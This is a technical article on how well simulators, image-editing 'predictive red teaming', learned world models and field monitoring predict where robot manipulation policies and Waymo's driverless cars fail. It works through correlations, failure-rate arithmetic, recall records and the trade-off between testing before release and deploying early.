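How well a simulator's ranking matches the real one also depends on how far apart the policies' success rates are. The four policies that RoboLab shares with RoboArena succeed in 28.0%, 15.5%, 5.0% and 3.4% of simulated episodes, and the larger gaps are easy for any reasonable test to reproduce. A random ordering of four policies would also be right one time in 24. On RoboDojo's real robots, the policies in second to eighth place succeeded between 3 and 13 times in 180 attempts, so a few lucky episodes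 can change their order.

Tests on real robots also revealed problems that were not apparent from the simulated scores. One policy, DM0, sent such unstable commands that the testers had to watch it closely for unsafe movements. Chen and colleagues also saw jerky movements from several policies in simulation, where they only lower the score, but on a real arm they can break equipment.

More importantly for a panel, the high correlations in MolmoSpaces and RoboLab concern how policies rank in ordinary tests. Both teams perturbed conditions only in simulation. In MolmoSpaces, π0.5's success fell to 2% with the wrist camera covered and to 20% with the outside camera covered. In two simple RoboLab tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 60% of episodes with the wrist camera displaced and 85% with the outside camera displaced. LIBERO-RIG also found π0.5 somewhat more sensitive to the wrist camera. Agreement among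 three simulators makes the weakness more plausible, but they may share the same flaws, such as images that are too clean. Moving the wrist camera on a real arm would settle the question.

### Matched perturbations and safety

In *MANIGUARD*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) perturbed matched scenes in simulation and on a real robot. They tested three policies on two kinds of task: taking an object from a crowded table, and opening a drawer without knocking anything over. They used the normal scene and scenes with a recoloured target or moved objects. For each of the twelve combinations of policy and test condition, they ran 30 simulated and 30 real episodes.

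The simulator and the robot ranked the policies in the same order in all four settings. Perturbations also changed the rate of safe success (success without a safety violation) in the same direction in simulation and on the robot in every comparison but one, where the real rate was already close to zero. Across the twelve combinations, simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 for success and 0.88 for safe success. Correlation shows only that the rates rise and fall together, so the simulated rates could still be consistently too high or too low. Four settings are also too few to show whether the simulator would rank a longer list of perturbations correctly.

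For safety violations, such as dropping something or knocking it over, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.09. In six cases the simulator ranked one policy as less safe than another, and the real results matched that ranking in two. Part of the mismatch may come from how violations were measured, since a program checked every step against written rules in simulation, while a person judged the episodes on the real robot. There may also have been little variation to compare, because no policy broke a rule on the crowded-table tasks in the benchmark's main simulated test.

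Even so, GR00T N1.6 had the same kind of accident in simulation and on the real robot, knocking an object over before opening the drawer. An operator can use a simulated panel to learn which accidents to prepare for, but should not rely on it to estimate how often they will happen.

### Dividing the work at the packing station

The station's testers can run the whole panel in simulation before using the real arm. If precision is as high as it was for the wheeled robot, a few real episodes will be enough to confirm most simulated failures. The testers should spend most of their time on the real arm checking conditions that passed in simulation, starting with those that depend on details the simulator may get wrong. Delay is one such condition, because its effect depends on how quickly the arm follows a command. Before simulating delay, the testers should measure how far the real arm moves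 towards its target in one control step and adjust the simulated arm to match.

The testers should also choose some of the passed conditions at random, because they won't guess all of the simulator's flaws. Suppose the policy passes 18 conditions in simulation, the testers draw ten of them for thorough tests on the real arm, and the policy passes all ten. The other eight could still include three harmful conditions, since a random draw of ten would miss all three about 7% of the time. If the policy fails even one of the ten, the simulator has missed a weakness, and the remaining eight need real tests as well.

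## Predicting failures from edited images and learned world models

A physics simulator needs a digital copy of the station, including a model of every object. Two newer methods start from camera images instead. Predictive red teaming edits the images to show a changed condition and estimates the success rate from how unfamiliar the edited images are to the policy. A world model is a neural network that generates video of what would follow from the policy's actions. Both methods have ranked visible changes fairly well, but they are poor at revealing faults in how the arm carries out its commands.

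### From an edited image to a predicted success rate

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, built a program called RoboART for policies that rely mainly on camera images. It works in five steps:

1. Take the first image from each of about 100 nominal episodes that the policy did not train on.
2. Give an image-editing model a written instruction, such as "add a person close to the table", and generate four edited versions of each image.
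3. Show the original and the four versions to a vision-language model, which picks the best version or discards the image if none matches the instruction.
4. Feed the edited images to the policy and measure how far each one lies from nominal images in the policy's internal representation.
5. Count the share of images beyond a threshold, called the anomaly rate, and subtract it from 1 to get the predicted success rate.

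The internal representation φ(o) is a list of numbers that the policy's network computes from image o before it chooses a movement. RoboART compares these numbers rather than the pixels, because a change that looks dramatic to a person may hardly affect what the policy acts on. The distance is an average over the k most similar nominal images o₁, …, o_k:

$$d(o)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_j)}{\lVert\phi(o)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(o_j)\rVert}\right)$$

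The threshold τ makes the anomaly rate on nominal images match the nominal failure rate. With n unedited images and a nominal success rate s₀, τ is the distance in position ⌈(n+1)s₀⌉ when the n distances run from smallest to largest. For a set S_f of edited images showing factor f, the prediction is then

$$\hat s_f=1-\frac{\left|\{o\in S_f: d(o)>\tau\}\right|}{|S_f|}$$

Suppose a policy at the packing station succeeds in 95% of nominal episodes and the testers have 100 unedited images. The threshold is the 96th smallest distance, say 0.12. The testers edit the images to show dimmer light, and the vision-language model discards ten of the edited images. If 18 of the remaining 90 are more than 0.12 from nominal, the anomaly rate is 20% and the predicted success rate is 80%.

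This threshold guarantees roughly the right answer in the nominal condition, even if the flagged images are unrelated to the episodes that fail, so only tests in changed conditions can show whether the method works.

### How accurate the predictions were

Majumdar and colleagues tested RoboART on a robot arm that grasps objects from a table, with one camera overhead and another on the wrist. They trained two diffusion policies, which produce a movement by gradually refining random noise. One also used a conventional motion planner for the longer movements. Both succeeded in about 65% of nominal episodes. The researchers then ran each policy at least 20 times in each of twelve conditions, for more than 500 real episodes. The conditions were three colours of light, three colours of table, four distracting objects, a person close to the table and a different table height.

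Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made almost no difference. RoboART correctly predicted this contrast, which would have been hard to guess.

The researchers also ran the anomaly detector on real first images from the changed conditions, to check it without the editing step.

| | Policy with motion planner | Plain diffusion policy |
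|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Mean error, edited images | 10 points | 19 points |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mean error, real images | 20 points | 21 points |

Majumdar and colleagues consider errors of up to 19 points roughly within the noise of 20 episodes, which is true of a single condition but not of an average over twelve. With 20 real episodes and 100 edited images per condition, even a perfect method would show a mean error of up to about 10 points. The result for the policy with a planner is therefore as good as this test could show, while the 19-point error for the plain policy includes real prediction errors.

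Real images did not make the predictions more accurate overall, so poor editing is probably not the main source of error. There were only about 20 real images per condition, but sampling noise explains at most about 13 of the 20 or 21 points. The rest must come mainly from treating unfamiliarity as failure.

The two policies also used different settings, with k = 5 and 3,000 nominal images for one and k = 10 and 500 nominal images for the other. A tester with a new policy has no perturbed episodes to use in choosing these settings. The test also did not include a policy as reliable as the packing station's. At 95% nominal success, the threshold depends on the few most unusual images in the set, so a handful of odd ones can shift every prediction.

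### What an edited first image cannot show

The edited images can be physically inconsistent. When RoboART changed the lighting, it left the shadows unchanged. It also edited the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new object could differ in shape or position between the two views. A real robot never receives such a pair of images, and the policy may react to the mismatch instead of the object.

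A method that judges only the first image misses failures that arise later. For example, the tray may look familiar in the first image, but the arm may still fail when its hand blocks the camera's view of the cup.

The method can't predict the effects of latent faults, which don't show in the first image. Delayed commands are one example, so RoboART would predict 95% success for the station's Policy B, which packs only 45% of cups when commands arrive late. Majumdar and colleagues give another, an object that is heavier but looks the same. Their twelve conditions also left out a moved camera and an unfamiliar starting pose, the two most harmful changes in LIBERO-Plus. A turned camera is hard to imitate by editing because the new view includes parts of the room that the original image doesn't contain.

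RoboART is therefore best suited to a quick first look at light, table colour and clutter. Its predictions can also guide the choice of new training data.

### World models as test environments

A world model allows testing to continue past the first image. The policy receives a starting image and outputs its next actions. The world model generates the images that should follow, the policy responds to those, and the loop continues until the episode ends. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

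With a learned world model, nobody has to build objects or tune their physics, as *SC3-Eval* (2026) points out, but small errors in the generated images can grow as the model predicts new images from its earlier ones. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) says these models are particularly useful for soft objects, which physics simulators handle poorly.

Some published tests of world models don't let the policy respond to the predicted images. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) gave a world model the starting image and the actions that each of six policies had already chosen. Over 90 matched sessions per policy, the model's predicted success rates had a correlation of 0.983 with the real ones. This shows that the model can predict the result of known actions, but a perturbation panel must also account for the different actions a policy may choose once the scene has changed.

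#### Google DeepMind's Veo simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) combines image editing with a world model and compares its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. Google DeepMind's team fine-tuned its video generator, Veo 2, on robot recordings to generate four camera views from a starting image and a sequence of arm poses. To create a changed condition, they edited the overhead image and had a second version of Veo 2 generate the other three views from it. All four views therefore come from one edited image, whereas RoboART edits each view separately. People judged the outcome of each eight-second generated episode.

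The team tested four changes: a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. They then recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the policy with the best nominal score, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would do the least harm, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. The success rates it predicted were too low throughout.

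The agreement is encouraging but based on only four conditions. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and with so few conditions, unrelated figures would produce a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.06, so the predictions put at least one pair of conditions in the wrong order. If there was only one such pair, its real success rates differed by 12 points, and it was probably the two sizes of toy.

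The videos also helped explain failures. When the instruction named an unfamiliar brush, the robot often reached for a familiar banana instead. In scenes edited to include hazards, the simulated robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. The team reproduced both unsafe actions with props on the real robot. This is a good use of a world model, because one convincing video is enough to justify a careful real test, and nobody has to put a hand near the arm to find the problem. But the videos also contain errors, such as an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles another.

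*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced the new robot models that Google DeepMind released in July 2026. The model card for the smallest, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists simulated and real-robot benchmarks and safety tests that tracked robustness to unfamiliar conditions. Neither document mentions a world model, so they don't show whether the Veo system became part of release testing.

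#### RoboWorld

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, automated the judging as well. They trained a world model partly on its own imperfect output so it would learn to continue from flawed images. They then ran eight policies in it from the starting images of real RoboArena tests, and GPT-4o scored the resulting 4,186 videos from 0 to 5. The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard and a rank correlation of 0.970. The evaluation took 100 hours on one type of graphics processor, or about a minute and a half for each 30-second episode.

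The scoring gives credit for partial progress because the world model often fails when the robot touches something, and objects may then break up or change shape. A robot scores 2 if it approaches the target without touching it, and 3 if the video breaks down at the moment of contact. When Jeon and colleagues counted only successes, the rank correlation fell to 0.922. In about 100 videos that people also scored, GPT-4o gave around one point more on average, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved.

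Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show eight extreme settings, including a spacecraft and a mine tunnel. The policies' scores in these settings still correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary leaderboard, but no real robot ran in them. If one policy would fail in a real mine, an accurate simulator's scores should differ from the ordinary leaderboard. The high correlation may mean that the policies are equally robust to the new surroundings, or that the world model fails to simulate their effect.

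### Videos that turn failures into successes

World models often generate a success where the real robot fails. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a humanoid that fails to lift a milk carton, while the generated video shows a clean lift. This is probably because most training videos show successful attempts. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both world models it tested made tasks easier than they are in reality, and *GigaWorld-1* (2026) reports the same bias for failures that depend on contact.

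*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examined Cosmos Policy's predictions in 231 failed episodes. The policy predicts a video of what its actions will lead to and a score for how well they will turn out. The video showed success in 58.0% of these failures, and the score predicted success in 71.4%. In a repaired version, the score's figure fell to 28.1% but the video's fell only to 45.0%, so a more accurate score doesn't guarantee a more accurate video.

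This bias hides brittleness, as a short calculation shows. Let g be the share of real successes that the world model shows as successes, and h the share of real failures that it shows as successes. If s is the real success rate, and g and h are the same in every condition, then

$$\hat s=g\,s+h\,(1-s),\qquad \widehat{\text{drop}}=(g-h)\cdot\text{drop}$$

If g = 1 and h = 0.58, Policy A's real fall from 95% to 50% with a turned camera would appear as a fall from 98% to 79%, or 19 points instead of 45. A world model that is too pessimistic also shrinks the difference, because its g is low. The predictions can still rank policies correctly.

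Further training can reduce the bias. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted success rates with those from a physics simulator in 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. Its training method cut the mean error from 12.9 to 7.1 points, mostly by removing false successes after failed grasps.

### WorldFailBench: right scores, wrong failures

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether world models reproduce the way policies fail. The researchers ran the same policies from the same starting scenes in seven world models and in a reference environment. Most of the results come from the physics simulator RoboTwin, with five policies, 20 tasks and 50 episodes per combination. They labelled each failure by type (a wrong plan or a badly executed movement) and by the stage at which it occurred.

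They also looked for places where a small change makes a policy fail. They moved, turned or resized one object in steps, and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 points in the reference simulator. They then measured these rates again with new episodes and checked whether each world model showed the same change. As a control, they compared two runs of the reference simulator.

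| | Simulator against itself | DW05 | Best of the seven world models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates across policies | 0.942 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Correlation of failure rates by stage | 0.903 | 0.052 | 0.095 |
| Mean error in how often each failure type occurs | 6.1 points | 15.9 points | 15.9 points |
| Right direction of change when an object moves | 100% | 55.6% | 68.5% |
| Right direction when it turns | 95.0% | 30.8% | 59.0% |
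| Right direction when its size changes | 100% | 28.8% | 75.8% |

DW05 predicted the differences in success between policies best, but its predictions of where each policy would fail were almost unrelated to the actual failures. It was also the worst of the seven on changes of size. In a task where the robot arranges blocks by size, the policy FastWAM failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of reference episodes and failed to place a block in 16%. The world model DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46% for these failures. An engineer who trusted its predictions would try to improve placing and leave grasping unchanged.

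The most important result for a panel is that the world model showed a smaller change than the reference simulator in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

The test is strict, though, because each pair lies where the reference simulator shows a sharp fall, and the world models ran only at those two points. A world model that put the same fall one step further along would appear to show no change, so the 95.2% doesn't prove that world models underestimate sensitivity over a factor's whole range. Still, a 20-degree error in where a policy starts to fail would be serious for anyone setting a tolerance.

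These findings don't contradict RoboWorld's high correlation. Jeon and colleagues averaged over hundreds of varied scenes for each policy, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared policies within one task at a time, and three of their five policies were versions of π0.5. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test RoboWorld's own model. Results also varied between tasks on a real humanoid robot, where A2World's correlation for the stage of failure was 0.467 for sweeping up trash and 0.055 for collecting clothes. Gao and colleagues warn in *Physical AI* that agreement holds only for the policies and measures tested. Even updating the policy can require a new check, because the update may bring the robot into situations that the world model handles badly.

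### A check before using a world model at the packing station

In principle, a world model can test a latent fault that image editing can't reach. The station's testers could rotate every command by 5 degrees before it enters the world model and check whether the hand still reaches the cup. But this requires a model that follows the altered commands, and *MiraBench* found that models often ignore changes to the actions that should cause a failure. In *World Models Dream of Success*, 49 of the failures involved a tilted wrist. The generated video showed success in all of them before the repair and in 81.6% afterwards. With h that close to 1, a policy could fail completely on the real arm and show almost no drop in the videos.

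The testers can measure this on their own equipment. They could give the world model the starting image and recorded commands from each of 40 failed episodes on the real arm, including some with rotated commands. If 20 of the resulting videos show the cup standing in the carton, h is about 0.5, and the world model will understate every drop in success rate by at least half. They should repeat the check with 40 successful episodes to estimate g, and have a person judge all 80 videos so that a lenient automatic judge doesn't distort the result. Unless h is low for each kind of fault, the testers should use the videos only to find accidents worth reproducing on the arm, never to remove a condition from the panel.

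## Finding the same weaknesses in the field

A weakness that the panel misses may still cause a failure in the field, called an escape. Either the panel did not include the condition that caused the failure, or it did and the testers saw no problem. Field use can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test, and it shows how often each condition occurs. But a rare weakness may take weeks or months to appear at a single station, and a large fleet may repeat the same failure hundreds of times before engineers fix it.

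### From a failure to a useful report

Suppose a worker at the packing station knocks the fixed camera during the night shift, and the arm drops a cup. The operator picks it up, restarts the robot and writes nothing down. In the morning a cleaner straightens the camera. For the engineers to learn of this weakness, someone would have had to notice the failure, trace it to the camera and report it.

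Write p for the share of episodes in which a condition occurs and f for the policy's failure rate under it. Let d be the share of those failures that someone notices, t the share of noticed failures that someone traces to the condition, and r the share of traced failures that reach the people who can act. The rate of useful reports per episode is then

$$\lambda=p\cdot f\cdot d\cdot t\cdot r$$

Suppose a condition occurs in 0.2% of episodes and raises the failure rate from 5% to 55%. If staff notice 80% of failures, trace a quarter of those and report half of what they trace, one failure in ten leads to a useful report. The condition would then produce one useful report per 9,100 episodes on average. A station that packs 500 cups a day would wait an average of about 18 days for the first report, and would need almost eight weeks for a 95% chance of getting one.

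On average, the first failure that someone reports is the tenth to occur under the condition. This average is 1/(d·t·r), which doesn't depend on p, so a rarer condition takes longer to discover but produces just as many failures by then.

Better tools can improve some of these steps. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, developed monitors that detect failures from inconsistent behaviour or a lack of progress, without training on examples of failures. Agia also developed a method for tracing failures to the training demonstrations that influenced them most. Tracing failures this way helps engineers decide which data to change, but they still have to find out what was different at the station.

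Tracing a failure to its cause is difficult even in a laboratory. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) describes 2,518 episodes with seven policies on three sets of low-cost robot arms. The operators moved the objects between episodes but didn't record the positions, so nobody can check whether the failures cluster in one part of the workspace. On one set, the front camera was misaligned for every policy except one. The misalignment may have lowered those policies' success rates, but the benchmark has no matched runs with an aligned camera to show by how much.

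### The same condition in a panel, at one station and in a fleet

The table gives expected numbers for the condition above.

| | 20 panel episodes in the condition | 1,000 episodes at one station | One day in a fleet running 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes in the condition | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Failures in those episodes | 11 | 1.1 | 22 |
| Failures expected there at the normal rate | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
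| Failures in all other episodes | – | 49.9 | 998 |

In 1,000 episodes at the single station, the condition adds one failure to about fifty ordinary ones. The number of ordinary failures varies by about seven in either direction by chance, so nobody would notice the extra one. The condition also has a 13% chance of never occurring in those episodes. Engineers who looked only at the overall failure rate would have to detect a rise from 5% to 5.1%. Even if they knew the normal rate exactly, that would take about 375,000 episodes, or two years at 500 cups a day.

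In the panel, 20 episodes under the condition are enough to distinguish a policy that fails 55% of the time from one that fails 5% of the time. The first fails at least five times in 99.8% of such tests, compared with 0.3% for the second. The panel has this advantage only because someone put the condition on the list, and the testers also have to run conditions that turn out to be harmless. A panel of 25 conditions with 20 episodes each takes 500 episodes, and in that many field episodes the robot would meet this particular condition once on average.

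A fleet meets the condition 40 times a day. If one failure in ten leads to a useful report, engineers receive about two reports a day, so they will probably learn of the weakness on the first day. But every robot runs the same policy, so every site has the weakness. If the repair takes eight weeks, the fleet will have about 1,100 extra failures in the meantime.

The fleet's logs help only if they record the relevant conditions, such as each camera's angle. An engineer can then see on the first evening that 22 of 40 episodes with a turned camera failed. Without the angles, those 22 failures are mixed in with about 1,000 others.

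The calculation also assumes that the condition occurs in scattered single episodes, but a knocked camera stays turned until someone straightens it. A share of 0.2% could mean that the camera is turned for one cup a day, or for one whole day in every 500. In the second case, the station has nearly an even chance of going a year without such a day, but loses about 250 extra cups when one occurs. Staff will certainly notice those losses, but the first such day may not come for a long time.

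### Why the panel's average doesn't predict field success

As long as the conditions don't overlap, the field success rate follows from the same frequency weighting as the overall failure rate F, with an extra term for conditions missing from the panel:

$$S_{\text{field}}=\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{panel}}p(c)\,s(c)+p_u\,s_u$$

Here p_u is the share of episodes in conditions that the panel doesn't contain, and s_u is the policy's success rate in those conditions. A plain average over the panel instead gives the same weight to a condition that occurs every hour as to one that occurs once a year.

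Policies A and B at the packing station both average 78% over their four perturbed conditions. Suppose the operator has two sites. At the first, people often knock the camera and the network is fast. At the second, the camera is well protected but the network is slow. The frequencies are invented, and every episode falls under one of the five conditions.

| Condition | Share of episodes, site 1 | Share of episodes, site 2 | Policy A: success | Policy B: success |
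|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 80% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Fixed camera turned | 8% | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| Dimmer light | 5% | 5% | 80% | 92% |
| Commands delayed | 1% | 8% | 90% | 45% |
| Instruction reworded | 6% | 6% | 92% | 85% |
| **Field success at site 1** | | | **90.4%** | **93.4%** |
| **Field success at site 2** | | | **93.2%** | **90.2%** |

The panel average underestimates the performance of both policies by at least 12 points at each site, and it doesn't show that the operator should choose Policy B for the first site and Policy A for the second. Combined with the frequencies from a site survey, the same panel results predict both how well each policy performs and which one is better at each site.

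The unlisted conditions limit how accurate the prediction can be. If they make up 2% of episodes, the field success rate is uncertain by up to 2 percentage points, however many episodes the testers run in the listed conditions. Field records can show how complete the list is. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the chance that the next observation is of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If engineers sort 400 field failures by cause and 12 of the causes appear only once, about 3% of future failures will have a cause that isn't on the list yet. The estimate is less reliable when failures come in clusters.

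Frequency also isn't the same as importance. The condition that occurs in 0.2% of episodes lowers field success by only 0.1 points, which hardly matters if the only cost is a dropped cup. To compare conditions by the harm they do, an operator can multiply by h(c), the average harm per failure:

$$H=\sum_{c}p(c)\,\bigl(1-s(c)\bigr)\,h(c)$$

If a failure could injure someone's hand, even a very rare condition can contribute most of H.

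### What Waymo's recalls show

Driverless cars have unusually detailed records of failures in use. In the United States, a company that recalls vehicles or their equipment for a safety defect files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that includes a chronology. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has filed several of these reports, which give the company's own account. A car is very different from a packing arm, but its failures also have to be noticed, traced and repaired.

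#### Gates and chains

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused injuries. Waymo wrote that it already knew of the weakness and was working on updates when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, but the improved software did not reach the whole fleet until 26 December 2024. Much of the delay therefore came after Waymo had found the weakness. Finding a weakness early is of limited use if the vehicles keep meeting the condition while engineers work on it.

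#### Stopped school buses

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces a different failure to one software release, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September 2025. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. The software could now wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and the company updated all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

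A car that passes a stopped school bus still completes its trip, so a count of completed trips would miss the failure. Outsiders found many of the cases. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a media report about a car in Atlanta prompted the federal investigation. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by late November, according to an email from NHTSA to Waymo (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo knew of 12 related citations, with no collisions.

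Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so there was one citation for roughly every 1.2 million miles. That rate depends on how often a car met a stopped bus, how often it then failed, and how often someone issued a citation. We can't tell from it whether the cars failed at one stopped bus in a hundred or one in two, whereas a panel measures that failure rate directly.

The problem continued after the repair. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes a case from 12 January 2026 in which the car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A panel that tested only the driving software would have counted the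 stop as a success. The test therefore has to include the remote assistants, just as a test of delay at the packing station has to include the station's own control software.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the repair was adequate, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The article gives 19 violations for Austin, the same number the district had counted a year earlier, so that figure doesn't show how many came after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but citations depend on someone seeing and reporting each violation.

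#### Floods and closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall prompted by a single event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo restricted driving the same day at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and later recalled 3,791 vehicles. It was still developing a final repair when it filed the report in May.

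Construction zones caused a longer series of failures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of events, updated the software and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June. These failures came in clusters, probably because one road closure affects every car that passes it, and an average failure rate per mile would hide the clustering.

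Similar failures occurred again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo still had no final repair at the end of November.

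#### Could a panel have contained these conditions?

| Weakness | Time from the first recorded event to a fleet-wide measure | Test that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | Almost 25 months, to a software repair | Barriers of different heights and colours across the road, by day and night |
| Stopped school buses | 8 weeks, to a software repair; violations continued | A stopped bus that the car partly blocks, repeated for every software release |
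| Flooded road | Same day, by restricting where and when cars drive | Standing water of different depths, approached at different speeds |
| Closed freeway lanes | 11 weeks, to a software repair; similar failures returned | Different layouts of signs and cones, with a second hazard nearby |

All four conditions are ordinary enough for a designer to list in advance, although the right test is easier to choose after a failure. The recall reports don't describe Waymo's tests before release, so we can't tell from them whether the company left these conditions out or tested them and missed the weakness. In the school bus failures and some of the construction zone failures, part of the cause was that the software also wrongly judged that the car was blocking another vehicle, or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard. A panel that tested a stopped bus or a row of cones alone might have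 found nothing.

### Robots that handle objects

There is much less field evidence on manipulation. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments of humanoid robots quadrupled in 2026 but that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. Few of them are therefore doing work that could reveal rare weaknesses.

Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*, repeats a newsletter's account of a trial by the robot maker AGIBOT. Six humanoids worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store and handled 1,730 tasks. Four finished the shift, one couldn't cope with stocking shelves, and one walked out of the store after it couldn't get around a full rubbish bin. A condition that occurs in 0.2% of tasks would come up three or four times in a trial of this size, so one shift can reveal some fairly rare problems. But a shop's bin fills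 up regularly, and someone surveying the store beforehand would probably have included a full bin in a panel.

In the same week, according to Neely, Xiaomi ran two humanoids through an eight-hour factory shift and reported no malfunctions, but it would not say how many parts they sorted. Without that number, nobody can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Neely advises buyers to ask for a log of how often a robot stops, what it does next and who notices.

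Trials at many unfamiliar sites fall between a panel and ordinary field use. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the company Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household-task trials in 30 homes that were new to them, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour. Testers don't have to list the conditions for such a trial, because the homes supply them. Thirty randomly chosen homes have a 96% chance of including a condition present in one home in ten, but only a 45% chance of including one present in one home in fifty. When a robot fails in a new home, the cause is harder to isolate than in a panel because many things differ at once.

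### Comparing a panel with the field directly

Researchers need panel results and field records for the same policy to measure how well panels predict field failures. LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-Plus provide only panel results, while Waymo's recall reports provide only field records. In a direct study, researchers would record the panel's predictions before releasing the policy, log the conditions of every field episode, and then sort the failures by whether they occurred under conditions the panel had flagged.

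Suppose engineers trace 60 field failures to changed conditions. Of these, 40 occurred in conditions the panel had flagged, 12 in conditions it had tested but not flagged, and 8 in conditions it had not included. The last two groups, 20 failures in total, are escapes. The 12 suggest that the panel ran too few episodes or tested the conditions unrealistically, and the 8 suggest that its list of conditions was incomplete.

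This share would mislead if the team had repaired the flagged weaknesses before release. The 40 failures would not have happened, so every remaining failure would be an escape, even though the panel had helped prevent two thirds of the failures. Researchers could avoid this by running the unrepaired policy in a supervised trial where failures do little harm. They should also count the flagged conditions in which the policy works well, because a panel that flagged every condition would have no escapes.

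### Testing first or deploying early

Broad testing before release matters because the robots share a policy, so one weakness affects all of them at once. The people who suffer from the failures, such as children getting on a school bus, often never agreed to take part in a test. Waymo's record also shows that finding a weakness in the field doesn't guarantee a quick or lasting repair.

Supporters of early deployment can reply that some of the necessary data doesn't exist until the robot starts work. In *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) explain that demonstrations don't cover the situations that a robot's own errors and delays create. They trained a Gemini Robotics model on two hours of demonstrations for each of three tasks on a humanoid. They then let it attempt each task 100 times and used the scored attempts both to evaluate the model and to train it further. After two such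 cycles, the success rate was close to 100%.

This is good evidence for practice on the real robot, but weaker evidence for early release to customers. The researchers supervised the attempts and used a fixed set of tests, so the result doesn't show how the policy would perform under other conditions. A team can collect such data in its own laboratory, where failures have minor consequences.

Waymo argues that its cars should keep driving because they are safer overall. Its chief safety officer told The Robot Report that they had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. If that is right, taking every car off the road until engineers have found all the weaknesses could lead to more injuries. But the Austin school district had asked only for a pause at the times when pupils get on and off buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school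 bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service and considered its software fixes sufficient. An average over all driving doesn't show whether the cars were safer than people around school buses. Human drivers also do poorly there, since five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident.

For a condition that designers can list, the choice between testing and waiting is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let n be the number of test episodes, k the cost of each, q the probability that the condition is harmful, M the number of extra failures before the field reveals the weakness and engineers stop it, and L the cost of one failure. If the test reliably finds the weakness and the team then prevents the failures, testing pays when

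$$n\,k<q\,M\,L$$

For example, testing the condition might take 20 one-minute episodes, and there might be a 10% chance that it is as harmful as the one in the earlier example.

| | Extra failures (M) | Testing pays if one failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| One station, eight weeks to repair | 37 | 5.4 minutes of work |
| Fleet, eight weeks to repair | About 1,130 | 11 seconds of work |
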